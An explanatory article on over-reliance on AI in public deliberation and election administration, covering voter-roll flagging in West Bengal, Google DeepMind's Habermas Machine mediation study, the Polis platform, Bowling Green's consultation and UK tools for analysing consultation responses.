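# Over-reliance on AI in public deliberation and electoral administration

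## What is being delegated to AI in public debate and elections?

Over-reliance on AI in public deliberation and electoral administration means depending on AI systems, when organising public debate or running elections, more than their tested accuracy warrants or so heavily that people can no longer check, correct or replace them. It grows out of delegation, which means giving an AI system a task that people did before, from drafting a notice to deciding a case. Governments, researchers and election authorities (called "electoral management bodies" in the professional literature) now delegate many such tasks, and the stakes vary widely.

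The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *AI in Action* (2026), a federal guide for local election officials, describes a fairly harmless use. Staff asked an AI system for a year's worth of social media posts reminding voters of deadlines, then checked the drafts for accuracy, adjusted the tone and added local context. In the Indian state of West Bengal, by contrast, software compared voters' details with electoral rolls from the early 2000s and flagged every mismatch as a doubtful record that needed checking. According to The Indian Express' *One 'logical discrepancy' category, two sets of data on notices served* (2026), about 11.7 million voters had to appear at hearings and prove their eligibility. Staff can correct a wrong date in a reminder post themselves, but a wrong flag leaves the voter to get the error corrected. As Jain reported in *'Logical Discrepancy' Category Allowed In Bengal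 SIR As Interim Arrangement* (28 October 2026), the Supreme Court of India has let the flags stand for now but has yet to decide whether they are lawful.

### Tasks in three areas

Some delegated tasks help people exchange views. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, a paper in favour of AI-assisted deliberation, cover most of these:

- summarising thousands of comments so that participants and officials can follow the discussion;
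- translating between languages, and putting technical material into simpler words;
- helping a participant express a view that he or she struggles to put into words;
- moderating, which includes checking for abuse and recommending comments to read;
- drafting a statement that a divided group might accept. A system that does this for a group whose members take part themselves is an AI mediator.

Other tasks turn many opinions into one result:

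- grouping participants by how they vote on each other's statements, as the online platform Pol.is does;
- predicting how each member of a group would rank several options, and combining the predictions;
- giving opinions or votes for one real, identifiable person who is absent (an AI representative);
- answering survey questions as a type of person, with no real individual who can correct the answer (a simulated respondent).

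The rest belong to the running of elections. The longest catalogue is Juneja (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence for Electoral Management*, written for International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy:

- searching voter rolls for duplicate, incomplete or outdated entries;
- verifying voters by signature, fingerprint or face;
- forecasting turnout and costs, and allocating staff and equipment;
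- drafting notices and training material, and answering voters' questions;
- monitoring campaigns;
- counting ballots and auditing the count.

Catalogues of this kind are a better guide to possible uses of AI than to which uses work. Juneja warned in 2024 that many of the uses were untested and came from industry or other fields of research. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission reports real cases, but it collected them from offices that had used AI successfully, so they are weak evidence of how often such attempts fail.

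### Degrees of delegation

The name of a task does not settle how much of it people have handed over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, used a scale of ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human operator. For public debate and elections four steps are enough:

1. The system drafts. It produces material, and a person decides what to do with it, as with the reminder posts.
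2. The system recommends. It proposes a particular action, and nothing happens until a person approves. Software at the Electronic Registration Information Center, which compares records for a group of American states, suggests to officials which voters have probably registered twice.
3. The system acts unless stopped. A discussion platform might hide a comment after an hour if no moderator objects.
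4. The system acts alone. People learn of the result afterwards, or only if they ask.

Human review, which requires a person to check an AI output before it takes effect, is possible at the first two steps. Once the system acts unless someone stops it, a moderator can still intervene, but the action goes ahead whether the moderator approves of it or fails to notice it.

Parasuraman and colleagues also split any job into stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, carrying it out) and allowed each stage its own level of automation. The distinction matters for the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that researchers at Google DeepMind built. The system generates a number of candidate statements, 32 for example, predicts how each member of the group would rank them, and shows the group the winner or the top few. The members then criticise the text and vote on revisions. From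 outside, the system appears only to draft, but it also selects among the candidates without human involvement, and nobody in the group reads the ones it discards.

An arrangement can also be at one step formally and at another in practice. In West Bengal, the software was formally limited to recommendations, and a registration officer decided. The Reporters' Collective, a group of Indian investigative journalists, found that officers had to review thousands of cases a day and perfunctorily signed off on tens of thousands of notices within two weeks. This contradicts what the Election Commission of India told the Supreme Court. Even at 2,000 cases in an eight-hour day, an officer would have about 14 seconds for each. If the finding is right, the software came close to acting unless an officer stopped it.

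### When reliance becomes excessive

The definition of over-reliance has two parts, and a system can pass one and fail the other. The more obvious part is accuracy. A guide from the U.S. Election Assistance Commission describes an office that wanted to forecast turnout during a primary election. Staff had data from five earlier primaries, so they had the AI system "predict" turnout for days when they already knew it, and refined the model against the real figures before using it. This gave the office some grounds for trusting the system. An office that published AI-generated minutes without reading them would have no such grounds. In another case in the guide, a transcript contained inappropriate words that no one had spoken.

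The other part concerns what people can still do when the system is wrong. Election Commission of India officials told the Hindustan Times (*Bengal voter revision hit by software errors, EC officials accept*) that local officers used to correct small spelling errors on the spot, and that correction takes longer once the system has flagged a voter. Even a very accurate system would raise this problem if the authority had let go everyone who knew how to do the work by hand. Voting security specialists apply a strict version of the same idea to vote counting. They call a voting system software-independent if an undetected software error cannot cause an undetectable change in the result. Paper ballots help achieve this if someone compares them with the machine's totals.

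Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, or to overlook problems it fails to flag. A clerk shows this bias by rejecting a good signature because the software scored it low, or by missing an obvious duplicate because the software did not flag it. Automation bias is a habit of individuals, whereas over-reliance describes how work is arranged, so the remedies differ. An officer with 14 seconds per case may thoroughly distrust the software and sign anyway. Training in scepticism would help that officer much less than a smaller caseload.

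Epistemic authority means having one's account of the facts, or of what people think, accepted without independent checking. Suppose a ministry receives 10,000 responses to a consultation and the minister reads a two-page summary. Whoever wrote the summary has epistemic authority over what the public said, at least until someone checks the responses. If an AI system wrote it, that authority passes in practice to the system and the people who configured it.

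Such a summary should preserve different things depending on whether the public was deliberating or only stating preferences. Deliberation is discussion in which people give reasons, hear others' reasons and may change their minds before a collective decision. Aggregation combines many individual opinions, rankings or votes into one result. For example, people at a meeting about whether a council should close a street to cars are deliberating when a shopkeeper explains when her deliveries arrive and some supporters of closure settle for closing the street after noon. If the meeting ends with a show of hands, counting them is aggregation.

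The rule used to combine people's preferences can change which option wins. Suppose three neighbours score two plans out of ten, giving Plan A 9, 9 and 1 and Plan B 6, 6 and 5. Adding up the scores favours A, by 19 to 17, while a rule that considers only the least satisfied person favours B, by 5 to 1. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, report that a predecessor of the Habermas Machine experimented with both kinds of rule. They also point out that combining scores treats one person's 9 as equal to another's, which may reward people who exaggerate. The Habermas Machine combines rankings instead.

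Over-reliance can occur without anyone intending harm, unlike deliberate misuse such as circulating a deepfake (a fabricated recording of a real person) to deceive voters. Juneja treats such threats separately from election authorities' own use of AI. Both problems can occur in the same case. A lobby might flood a consultation with machine-written comments because it knows that officials will read only the summary, but the fault that matters here would be the officials' dependence on the summary.

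### Language models, character recognition and fixed rules

News reports and official documents apply the word "AI" to several technologies that go wrong in different ways.

A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to estimate which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next. Developers usually train it further, for example on people's ratings of its answers. To write a reply, the model picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If a voter asks for the registration deadline in a small county, the model will readily produce a date in the right form, because it has learned from many sentences about deadlines, whether or not it ever learned that county's rule. The same procedure generates true and false dates, and both read equally well. Practitioners call the false ones hallucinations. Connecting the model to a search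 engine or official documents helps, but it can still misstate what it retrieves. Tessler and colleagues see a trade-off in the fact that language models do not follow prescribed rules, which lets them handle opinions phrased in any way but also makes it hard to show how an output came about.

Character recognition is a narrower task, which is to identify the letters or digits in an image of a page. Modern versions also use machine learning, but legible marks have a correct reading, so anyone with the page can find and count the errors. Most problems come from poor input, such as faded scans.

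With fixed if-then rules, a programmer writes the condition and the computer applies it the same way every time, without any learning. One of the tests in India, according to The Reporters' Collective, flagged any voter whose cited grandparent was less than 40 years older. If a woman has a daughter at 19 and that daughter has a child at 19, the woman is 38 years older than her grandchild, so the software will flag the grandchild. The computer has applied the rule correctly, but the rule is a poor guide to who is entitled to vote.

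Real systems often use these technologies in sequence. Officials told Hindustan Times that the Indian software read old voter lists in Bengali, converted them into English text and compared spellings, so it could flag a Mondal who appeared as Mandal. It is unclear from their account whether the conversion into English used machine learning. One official said the comparison simply marked differences in spelling. The Star's *India voter register deletions spark outrage over AI use and poll fairness* (2026) nevertheless attributed millions of deletions to an "AI-based algorithm".

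Even specialists use the term "AI" loosely. Juneja uses a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development that includes linear regression and probabilistic pattern matching, as long as the system infers from its input how to produce an output. Hand-written age rules fit that definition badly, because a person, not the system, made the inference. The distinction affects what a voter needs to challenge a decision: for a learned model, the voter needs error rates, preferably for each community separately, while for an age rule, the voter only needs to see the rule and find a family that is an exception to it.

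### Why institutions delegate

Serious deliberation is expensive. A deliberative poll, which measures opinion after a representative sample of citizens has discussed an issue, requires trained facilitators, careful sampling, a venue and payments to participants. Enríquez and colleagues note that even well-funded polls reach only a few hundred people, and that citizens' assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members. With software, the cost of each additional participant is mainly computation, and Enríquez and colleagues estimate that this cost falls roughly tenfold each year for output of equal quality. Translation could also include residents who are excluded when a public hearing is held in one language.

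Election offices use AI for more mundane reasons. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, observes that many have no dedicated communications staff. A tool that drafts press releases is very useful to them, even after counting the time spent on review. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission also cites growing workloads, but advises offices against starting their use of AI with legal determinations or mission-critical processes.

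Another reason to use AI is speed. Tessler and colleagues describe how the United States revised its rules for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and advocates took part in repeated rounds of consultation, and patient groups and medical practitioners praised the outcome, but the process took 20 years. This is a good example of why people want faster deliberation, but it is weaker evidence that AI would provide it, because it does not separate the time spent reading and summarising views from the time spent settling real conflicts of interest.

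### Fishkin's trilemma

The political scientist James Fishkin argued that democratic institutions struggle to combine mass participation, equality between voices and good discussion. Tessler and colleagues give an example of each trade-off. A mass vote includes everyone and counts everyone equally, but doesn't require anyone to think the matter through. Open online forums allow wide participation and argument, but organised groups can dominate them. Deliberative polls protect equality and thoughtful discussion by keeping the numbers small.

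Whether AI can ease the trilemma depends on what causes it. If the obstacle is the cost of facilitators and venues, cheap software should help a good deal. But part of the obstacle is human attention. If 10,000 people each write 100 words, one participant reading at 250 words a minute would need about 67 hours to read the resulting million words, so someone or something has to choose what each person sees. Enríquez and colleagues maintain that AI can prompt reflection, synthesise opinions and moderate without reaching conclusions for participants. That is plausible for a prompt that asks people to reconsider a comment before posting it. It is less plausible for synthesis, because any summary of a million words omits nearly all of them, and they acknowledge that language models' summaries often under-represent minority views. They also hold that the work of understanding other people's positions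 cannot be compressed without losing what makes deliberation valuable, which limits how much time even a perfect summary could save.

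## Can an AI mediator write a statement that a divided group accepts?

Members of a group of five can read each other's opinions in a minute or two, but finding wording they will all accept is harder when they disagree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested whether Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine could find such wording. Their British participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators in 56% of comparisons, and groups were slightly less divided afterwards. However, the mediators were amateurs, and the groups' agreements had no practical consequences.

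The system is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who, as the designers read him, thought that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. The designers modelled the system on a "caucus mediator", who meets each party privately and then proposes something that all of them might accept.

### How the system produces a statement

In the main experiments, a round on one question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, took about 15 minutes:

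1. Each participant has five minutes to write an opinion in private. Most gave reasons as well as a position, and the average length was 65 words.
2. A language model takes in all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A smaller model compares one person's opinion with the candidates and predicts how that person would rank them. It repeats this for every member.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system runs the process several times to obtain several winners.
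5. Participants rate and rank these winners themselves, and the same voting rule selects one.
6. Each participant writes a private critique of the selected statement. The system uses the critiques, the opinions and the statement to produce revised versions, which participants rank again.
7. Participants choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind published in 2022. The one that drafts has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), and the designers trained it further on statements that earlier participants had rated highly. The one that predicts has 1.4 billion and learned from earlier participants' rankings. It gives each statement a score *r* for each person, and the difference between two scores determines how likely that person is to prefer one statement to the other:

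P(prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A scores one point more than B, the probability is about 73%. The training data came from 2,473 people in 578 groups.

Tessler and colleagues collected all their data between January and August 2023, so the results describe a system several generations behind current models. A newer model might well write better statements, but they found that their specially trained system outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and more modern Google model that was given only instructions.

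### The Schulze method

The voting rule is the Schulze method, which Markus Schulze set out in a 2011 paper. It first compares options two at a time. Suppose five residents rank three statements about a shopping street. Statement A would close the street to cars all day, B would close it to cars only after noon, and C would leave it open.

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
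|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 3 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | B | A |
| 5 | C | B | A |

Residents 3, 4 and 5 rank B above A, and residents 1, 2 and 3 rank B above C. B beats each rival by three votes to two and wins, although only one resident put it first. If only first choices had counted, A and C would have tied for the lead and B, the compromise, would have come last.

A group's preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose that in a group of seven, three people rank the statements A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3, so every statement loses to another. The Schulze method resolves this by comparing chains of victories. A chain is as strong as its weakest victory, measured by the number of people on the winning side. X outranks Y if the strongest chain from X to Y is stronger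 than the strongest chain back, and the winner is an option that no other option outranks. Here, A outranks C because the chain from A to C through B has a strength of 5, while C's direct victory over A has a strength of only 4. A also outranks B, because its direct victory has a strength of 5 and the chain from B back to A through C has a strength of 4, so A wins.

The designers wanted a rule under which near-copies of a statement do not split the vote, since a model that drafts 16 statements on one question will probably repeat itself. If three of five residents favour closing the street, their first choices might split two to one between two almost identical statements for closure. A statement against closure, with the other two residents' first choices, would then tie for the lead on first choices. In two-way comparisons, each closure statement still beats it by three to two.

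### The comparison with human mediators

The study involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, most of them from an online crowdsourcing platform. The researchers registered their sample sizes and main analyses in advance. To compare the Habermas Machine with human mediators, they formed 75 groups of six (439 participants) and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. Mediators received training and could raise their pay by up to about half if the group preferred their statements. In each round, the group saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, with no critiques or revisions.

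Participants preferred the AI's statements in 56% of judgements. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports this figure as a share of participants, which is a different and stronger claim. Participants also endorsed the AI's statements more strongly, and the odds of a higher rating were about a third greater than for the mediators' statements. Part of the advantage may come from length, because the AI's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, and length affected both rankings and ratings. The difference in endorsement remained after the researchers adjusted for length.

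Another 155 people judged the statements as outsiders. They found the AI's clearer and more informative than the human ones, better at capturing the majority's view, and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. According to the paper's summary, the AI's statements were also perceived as fairer. But when the outsiders judged directly whether a statement summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view, they saw no significant difference between AI and human statements.

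A professional mediator might have done better than these amateurs, and would normally have been able to ask questions. Tessler and colleagues emphasize speed and scale more than outperforming humans. Their system took seconds, while the mediators took several minutes.

### Critiques, agreement and minority views

Three further cohorts, with 1,692 people in 349 groups, went through the full procedure and preferred the revised statement to the initial one in 64% to 68% of cases. Participants might simply have liked the version they had just worked on, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people, all of whom wrote critiques. The system used the critiques for only some of the revised statements. The groups ranked those statements higher, so the critiques evidently improved the text.

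To measure agreement, the researchers took the percentage of a group on one side of an issue and subtracted the percentage on the other. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20, and one that splits four to one scores 60. The score rose by an average of about eight points over a session. One person joining the larger side in a group of five adds 40 points, so the average is equivalent to about one such switch in every five discussions. In one cohort, the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. But participants said they had not moved in 60% of rounds, and had moved towards the group's opinion in 30%.

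In a separate experiment, 372 people rated one another's written opinions without a mediator, and agreement did not change. Mediation therefore probably contributed something beyond exposure to other people's views. The experiment does not show that AI mediation works better than conversation, because nobody in it had a conversation. In an exploratory analysis, convergence was similar in rounds that the human mediator won, so the private exchange with a mediator may matter more than whether the mediator is a person or a machine.

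A system that seeks broad approval could get it by pleasing the majority. To check for this, the researchers used software to convert each opinion and statement into a list of 768 numbers and placed each text on a line between "disagree" and "agree". They then estimated how much the minority's opinions contributed to the position of the group statement. Minorities made up 29% of members on average. Their opinions also had a weight of 29% in the initial statements, which rose to 36% after the critiques.

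That is encouraging evidence about positions, but weaker evidence about reasons. Scores on this line had a correlation of 0.64 with participants' own ratings, so they captured about 41% of the variation. A statement can also sit at the right distance between two camps while omitting what the smaller one said. If a shopkeeper opposes closing a street because her deliveries come at nine, a phrase such as "some residents have concerns" might move the score in her direction without the council learning about the deliveries. The majority also grew more often (in 29% to 32% of rounds) than the minority did (in 20% to 26%).

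### The virtual citizens' assembly

In April and May 2023 the researchers worked with the Sortition Foundation, which recruits for citizens' assemblies, to bring together 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. Participants met online for an hour a week over three weeks and considered nine questions in small groups. The assembly had no expert testimony or fact-finding phase, both of which are standard in a citizens' assembly.

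Participants rated the statements about as highly as the earlier cohorts had, and group agreement rose again. In an exploratory analysis, opinion across the assembly shifted in a consistent direction on five of the nine questions. Support rose from 60% to 75% for reducing the prison population, from 39% to 51% for making it easier to enter the country as an asylum seeker, from 42% to 57% for encouraging national pride, from 77% to 85% for a higher minimum wage, and from 75% to 80% for reaching net zero. The statistical evidence for the last three shifts was weaker, and views on Brexit did not change.

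Four of those five shifts were towards positions that British voters would probably call left of centre, so it matters whether the model influenced them. The researchers checked whether groups moved further towards agreement when the AI's statements leaned that way, and found no significant relationship. This is evidence against a strong bias of that kind, but it doesn't rule out a small one, or one that comes from the model wording some arguments more persuasively than others.

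### Work since 2024

Google DeepMind published the questions and participants' feedback, so outsiders can build on the work. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) describes a partial re-creation in which Gemma 2, a much smaller Google model, wrote the statements. The experiment varied the number of candidate statements from one to 50. Each result was scored by how improbable the statement was, according to a language model, from the viewpoint of the worst-served participant, so lower scores were better. One scoring model gave 15.54 for a single candidate and 15.55 for 50, and another gave 12.20 and 12.82. With a single candidate there is nothing to vote on, so the predicted election did not improve the statements on this measure.

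The designers found the opposite when they tested the system with parts removed. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a follow-up paper that Tessler and colleagues first published in 2025, reports that the simulated election contributed most to endorsement. The results are compatible, since people judged the statements in the original study and software scored them in the later one. But together they make the value of the election less certain, and only a new trial with people could settle the question.

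Palomo Hernández wrote in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) that the system had been tested only in experiments its designers controlled. British councils have begun to try other digital tools. In *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* (2026), the think tank Demos reports on a trial it ran with the London borough of Camden. After more than 1,200 residents answered a question about adult social care, 41 of them discussed it in three online sessions. Unlike the participants in DeepMind's study, these residents spoke to one another.

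### A process without conversation

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, considers that difference fundamental. In *Computation and Deliberation*, a post on the *Communications of the ACM* blog, BLOG@CACM, he asks readers to imagine people in separate pods who develop policy by communicating only with the machine. He says this is not deliberation. He argues that disagreements and emotional reactions help people understand the values behind an opinion, and that the study did not measure whether participants came to respect or trust those they disagreed with. Palomo Hernández objects that participants only write opinions and rate texts, and so never defend a reason to someone who rejects it.

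Tessler and colleagues, who include several of the designers, respond to Sætra's criticism in a follow-up paper. They defend private mediation by arguing that people may speak more frankly when nobody can judge their views. In surveys after the experiments, most participants felt that they had influenced the result, and hardly any felt unwelcome pressure to adopt a view. The paper also cites a study of Stanford University's online platform for deliberative polls, where participants rated discussions with an automated moderator as highly as those with a human one. That is weak support for the Habermas Machine, because people on the Stanford platform talk to each other by video. Tessler and colleagues largely concede the point about trust and empathy. They say that such ties are mostly absent, and that whether a proposal can be good or lasting without them is still an empirical question.

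Some evidence suggests that a group can use AI and still talk. Revel (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, assigned 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups to different kinds of preparation. Some participants first reflected on the issue with a chatbot instructed to structure their thinking without steering it, then deliberated with other people. Their discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on an index of discourse quality than those of groups with no preparation, and 0.27 higher than those of groups that had reflected unaided. The chatbot users also reported more empathy with people who disagreed. In Camden, Demos reported that residents got on better in audio-only rooms if they had first seen each other on video, and that several wanted to keep the video on. This is an organiser's impression and much weaker evidence than Revel's experiment.

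Sætra's objection therefore holds where people meet to build relationships, for example between neighbours who must live with the outcome. It has less force if a group only needs a text to discuss. Even then, participants hear other people's reasons only as the system has rewritten them, so the process as a whole only loosely counts as deliberation.

### Agreement as the goal

Palomo Hernández mainly objects that the Habermas Machine treats agreement as the purpose of deliberation. He argues that its designers misread Habermas, who asked participants to be open to agreement and to keep every outcome open to challenge, and who called consensus itself "unattainable". According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, another critic, Volpe, makes much the same point. On this view, a discussion that ends in irreconcilable positions can still succeed because people have tested their claims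 in public, whereas the Habermas Machine would have failed if its discussion ended that way.

The designers' follow-up paper contains an answer to Palomo Hernández, whom it does not mention. Tessler and colleagues define common ground as whatever participants accept for the purposes of the conversation, even if they do not personally believe it. The statement may include points of both agreement and disagreement, and so set the agenda for the next meeting. They describe it as a non-binding proposal that participants can criticise or reject.

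The system can leave a disagreement standing, since nothing in the software forbids a statement that records one, and a participant can rate any statement "strongly disagree". The complaint that its incentives favour agreement is harder to dismiss. The designers trained the system on what people endorse and judged it largely by the same standard. Every completed round ended with a winning statement, and a group had no way to declare that it had no common ground. Tessler and colleagues themselves worry that optimising for endorsement in large groups could lead to "short, bland statements that say little of substance". An organiser could reduce the risk by adding a "no common ground" option and by asking the losing side whether the text states its reasons correctly.

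### Preferences taken as given

Palomo Hernández also objects that the system takes people's preferences as fixed and maximises their satisfaction, whereas deliberation should help people work out what they ought to want. He calls this utilitarian. The label fits the system's 2022 predecessor, which could add up predicted scores, but not the 2024 system, which combines rankings. Participants' preferences also changed during the experiments, which suggests that the process did more than record them.

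His reply to the last point is that people changed their minds in response to text that an algorithm expected them to accept, and never had to answer one another's arguments. The experiments cannot rule this out, because they tracked people's positions and not their reasons for changing them. A more specific problem is that the system chooses the first statements by predicting each person's preferences from a paragraph they wrote before seeing anyone else's view, so someone who would have welcomed an unexpected compromise may never see it.

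The predictions can also be wrong more often for some people than for others. Tessler and colleagues warn that language models may misjudge people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. They propose two changes, neither of which was part of the 2024 experiments. Participants could see and correct the predicted rankings during the session, and the system could ask them a question when a prediction is uncertain. Either change would make over-reliance less likely, because people could check the one step that is now hidden from them.

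Palomo Hernández also criticises how the researchers chose the topics. A language model generated 10,000 questions from 175 examples, and the team removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. But he accepts that this step is not strictly part of the Habermas Machine, and a community using the system could set its own questions. The screening still affects the evidence, because it probably removed some of the disputes in which people most need a mediator.

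### The appearance of neutrality

People may also accept a statement more readily because a machine wrote it. Sætra fears that participants who regard AI as impartial will examine its text less closely, which would be a form of automation bias. According to MINT's summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argued in a May 2025 letter to *Science* that trust in the system may come from a misunderstanding of design choices such as the ranking method.

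Tessler and colleagues expect the opposite problem, that people will distrust a sound result because an algorithm produced it, and they recommend explaining openly how the system works. Both reactions are plausible. The researchers told participants that an algorithm had written the group statements, and none of the seven evaluation experiments varied what people believed about who wrote them. An inexpensive test would be to show several groups the same text, telling some that a person wrote it and others that an AI did.

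### Stakes, strategy and repeated use

Participants earned a fee for discussing national policy for about an hour. The wording of the group's statement did not affect anyone's rent, street or asylum claim, so participants lost nothing by accepting a compromise. Tessler and colleagues say it is an open question whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real, and whether trust in the system could withstand political conflict.

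They also acknowledge that the system assumes participants are sincere. In the shopping street example, residents 4 and 5 want the street left open but can live with the afternoon closure. If both pretend to like the afternoon closure least and rank the statements C, A, B, then A beats B by four to one, while B still beats C and C still beats A, each by three to two. Under the Schulze method, A and C now tie and the compromise, B, loses. If a coin toss breaks the tie, the two residents have an even chance of getting their favourite or the outcome they like least, instead of a result they could tolerate.

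The predicted election may be easier to manipulate, because the system infers rankings from what people write. Rankings are meant to discourage exaggeration, but participants can still exaggerate in their written opinions. If someone writes that any daytime closure would ruin the neighbourhood, the model may predict that they would rank every compromise low. And since critiques increased the weight of minority opinions in the experiments, participants might learn to object strongly whatever they think of the draft. Most people would not discover this in one session, but a residents' association that used the system every month might. The experiments do not show what the association's statements would look like after a year.

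The study also did not test groups larger than about five. For 1,000 residents, Tessler and colleagues suggest 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then among the tables in clusters of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at each level, which is better than having to trust one text drawn from 1,000 opinions that nobody has read. But if one resident in ten holds a view and the tables are mixed, a resident with that view will usually be alone or nearly alone at the table, and the view could be lost in any of the three rounds of compromise. Every resident must still read, write and vote. *Habermolt* (2026) tries to remove that burden by sending AI representatives instead.

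## Can AI summarise what thousands of people tell their government?

Groups that use the Habermas Machine have about five members, whereas a government consultation can attract more than 100,000 responses. AI tools can probably sort these responses into common themes about as consistently as civil servants do. They are less reliable with arguments that only a few people make, and official evaluations provide little evidence of how many of these arguments the tools miss.

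### How Polis works

The online platform Polis avoids summarising free text by having people vote on it. Participants submit short statements, such as "The council should close the street to cars after noon", and mark other people's statements "agree", "disagree" or "pass". Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, describes how the software turns these votes into a map of opinion:

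1. It records the votes in a matrix, with a row for each participant and a column for each statement.
2. Nobody has time to vote on everything, so it fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement.
3. It compresses the matrix into two dimensions with principal component analysis, a standard technique that keeps as much of the variation between participants as possible. People who vote alike end up close together.
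4. It sorts participants into clusters by placing a set number of centres so that the total squared distance from participants to their nearest centre is as small as possible.

Polis then looks for statements that every cluster supports, and these may not be the most popular ones. Suppose 80 participants form one cluster and 20 form another. A simple way to score a statement is to multiply the two clusters' rates of agreement:

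| Statement | Cluster of 80 | Cluster of 20 | All participants | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the street all day | 95% | 5% | 77% | 0.05 |
| Allow only deliveries before 10 a.m. | 70% | 80% | 72% | 0.56 |

The all-day closure gets more votes, but the delivery rule has far more support across the divide.

Grossi finds some of these steps hard to justify democratically. Filling in missing votes attributes opinions to people who never expressed them, and someone with unusual views may be put in a cluster whose centre is far from their own position. Still, anyone who has the votes can repeat the calculation.

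A language model, by contrast, reads free text, including people's reasons, and writes the summary itself. Because nobody can in practice retrace how it produced an output, Grossi would lean towards simpler algorithms for high-stakes decisions, even if they perform less well. That is a good reason to count votes instead of using a model to work out who agrees with whom. It is a weaker reason to avoid models when sorting free text into themes, because officials can check each label against the response without knowing how the model chose it.

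### The Bowling Green consultation

Warren County, Kentucky, which includes the city of Bowling Green, used both methods in early 2025 to find out what people hoped the county would become. It has about 150,000 residents and expects 233,000 by 2050. Doug Gorman, the county's elected leader, told PBS that a town hall meeting would draw 23 people, 20 of them unhappy. According to the public report, *We Asked. You answered*, 7,890 residents cast 1,034,868 votes over 33 days. PBS's *How a Kentucky Community Is Using AI* puts this at about 10% of the city's residents, but it is closer to 5% of the county's.

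Horowitz (2025) reported in *BG 2050* that residents had submitted about 5,500 statements by the final week, and that moderators had cut these to nearly 3,500, mainly by removing repetition. The final total was 3,940, according to *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* by Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped run the consultation. Residents voted on an average of 131 statements each, so about 97% of possible votes were never cast. The organisers stored no demographic data, which protected privacy but means nobody can tell whether renters, for example, took part in proportion to their numbers.

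Jigsaw's Sensemaker software used Google's Gemini model to sort the statements into topics and write summaries. The public report marks the AI-written summaries with an asterisk and advises readers to verify its conclusions before basing decisions on them.

This was sound advice, because none of the short topic summaries at the top of the report mentions a disagreement. A year later, planners used the votes to measure how evenly support for each idea was spread across the clusters. Their analysis, published by the county's planning initiative, BG 2050 (2026), found mixed reactions to rent regulation, fluoride and nuclear energy, and a negative response to branding Bowling Green as an "AI capital". Other parts of the public report showed that residents agreed on some things more than others, but an official who read only the opening summaries would have missed these disputes.

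Eight groups of volunteers also reviewed the results alongside their own discussions. In April 2026 they recommended nine priorities to the county's governing body (BG 2050 Initiative, *BG2050 Strategic Plan*, 2026). These include lifelong learning, wellness and a consistent "story" about the region. None is specifically about traffic, although the planners found congestion was one of residents' most immediate concerns. The county may deal with traffic in its separate land-use plan. People rather than software chose the priorities, but a resident would struggle to tell how much the million votes influenced the choice.

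Jigsaw advertises that the project produces insights "in minutes rather than months". But the volunteers presented their recommendations more than 13 months after voting closed, so reading the statements was evidently a small part of the work.

### The UK government's Consult tool

The UK government runs around 600 consultations a year, and its Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to analyse the free-text answers. Consult first identifies common themes in the answers to a question. Officials edit and approve the list, and a language model then labels each answer with one or more themes. A dashboard shows how often each theme appears and lets officials read the original answers.

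The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes a test of Consult on a consultation about disability benefits. In the test, 125 reviewers checked Consult's labels and changed any they disagreed with. Two reviewers checked each of 17,000 answers in the first phase, and one reviewer checked each of 70,738 in the second.

The main measure was the F1 score, which penalises both missing and superfluous labels. If a reviewer gives an answer themes A, B and C, and Consult gives it only A and B, then all of Consult's labels are right (a precision of 1) but it has found two of the three themes (a recall of 2/3). The score is

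F1 = 2 × (1 × 2/3) / (1 + 2/3) = 0.8

Consult scored an average of 0.816 against a single reviewer, while pairs of reviewers scored 0.710 against each other. The Incubator concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process.

The comparison favours Consult, however, because the reviewers started from its labels. If two editors correct the same draft, each edited version is usually closer to the draft than to the other version, unless they make the same corrections. The reviewers, whose median check took 19 seconds, may also have let doubtful labels stand, which would be automation bias.

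The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports a fairer test of a similar tool. The tool scored 0.75 when the department compared its labels with those of researchers who had not seen its output, and 0.93 in live consultations, where reviewers edited its labels. The two tests used different questions, so the gap does not measure exactly how far the reviewers deferred to the tool. But it is a good reason not to treat 0.93, or Consult's 0.816, as a simple measure of accuracy.

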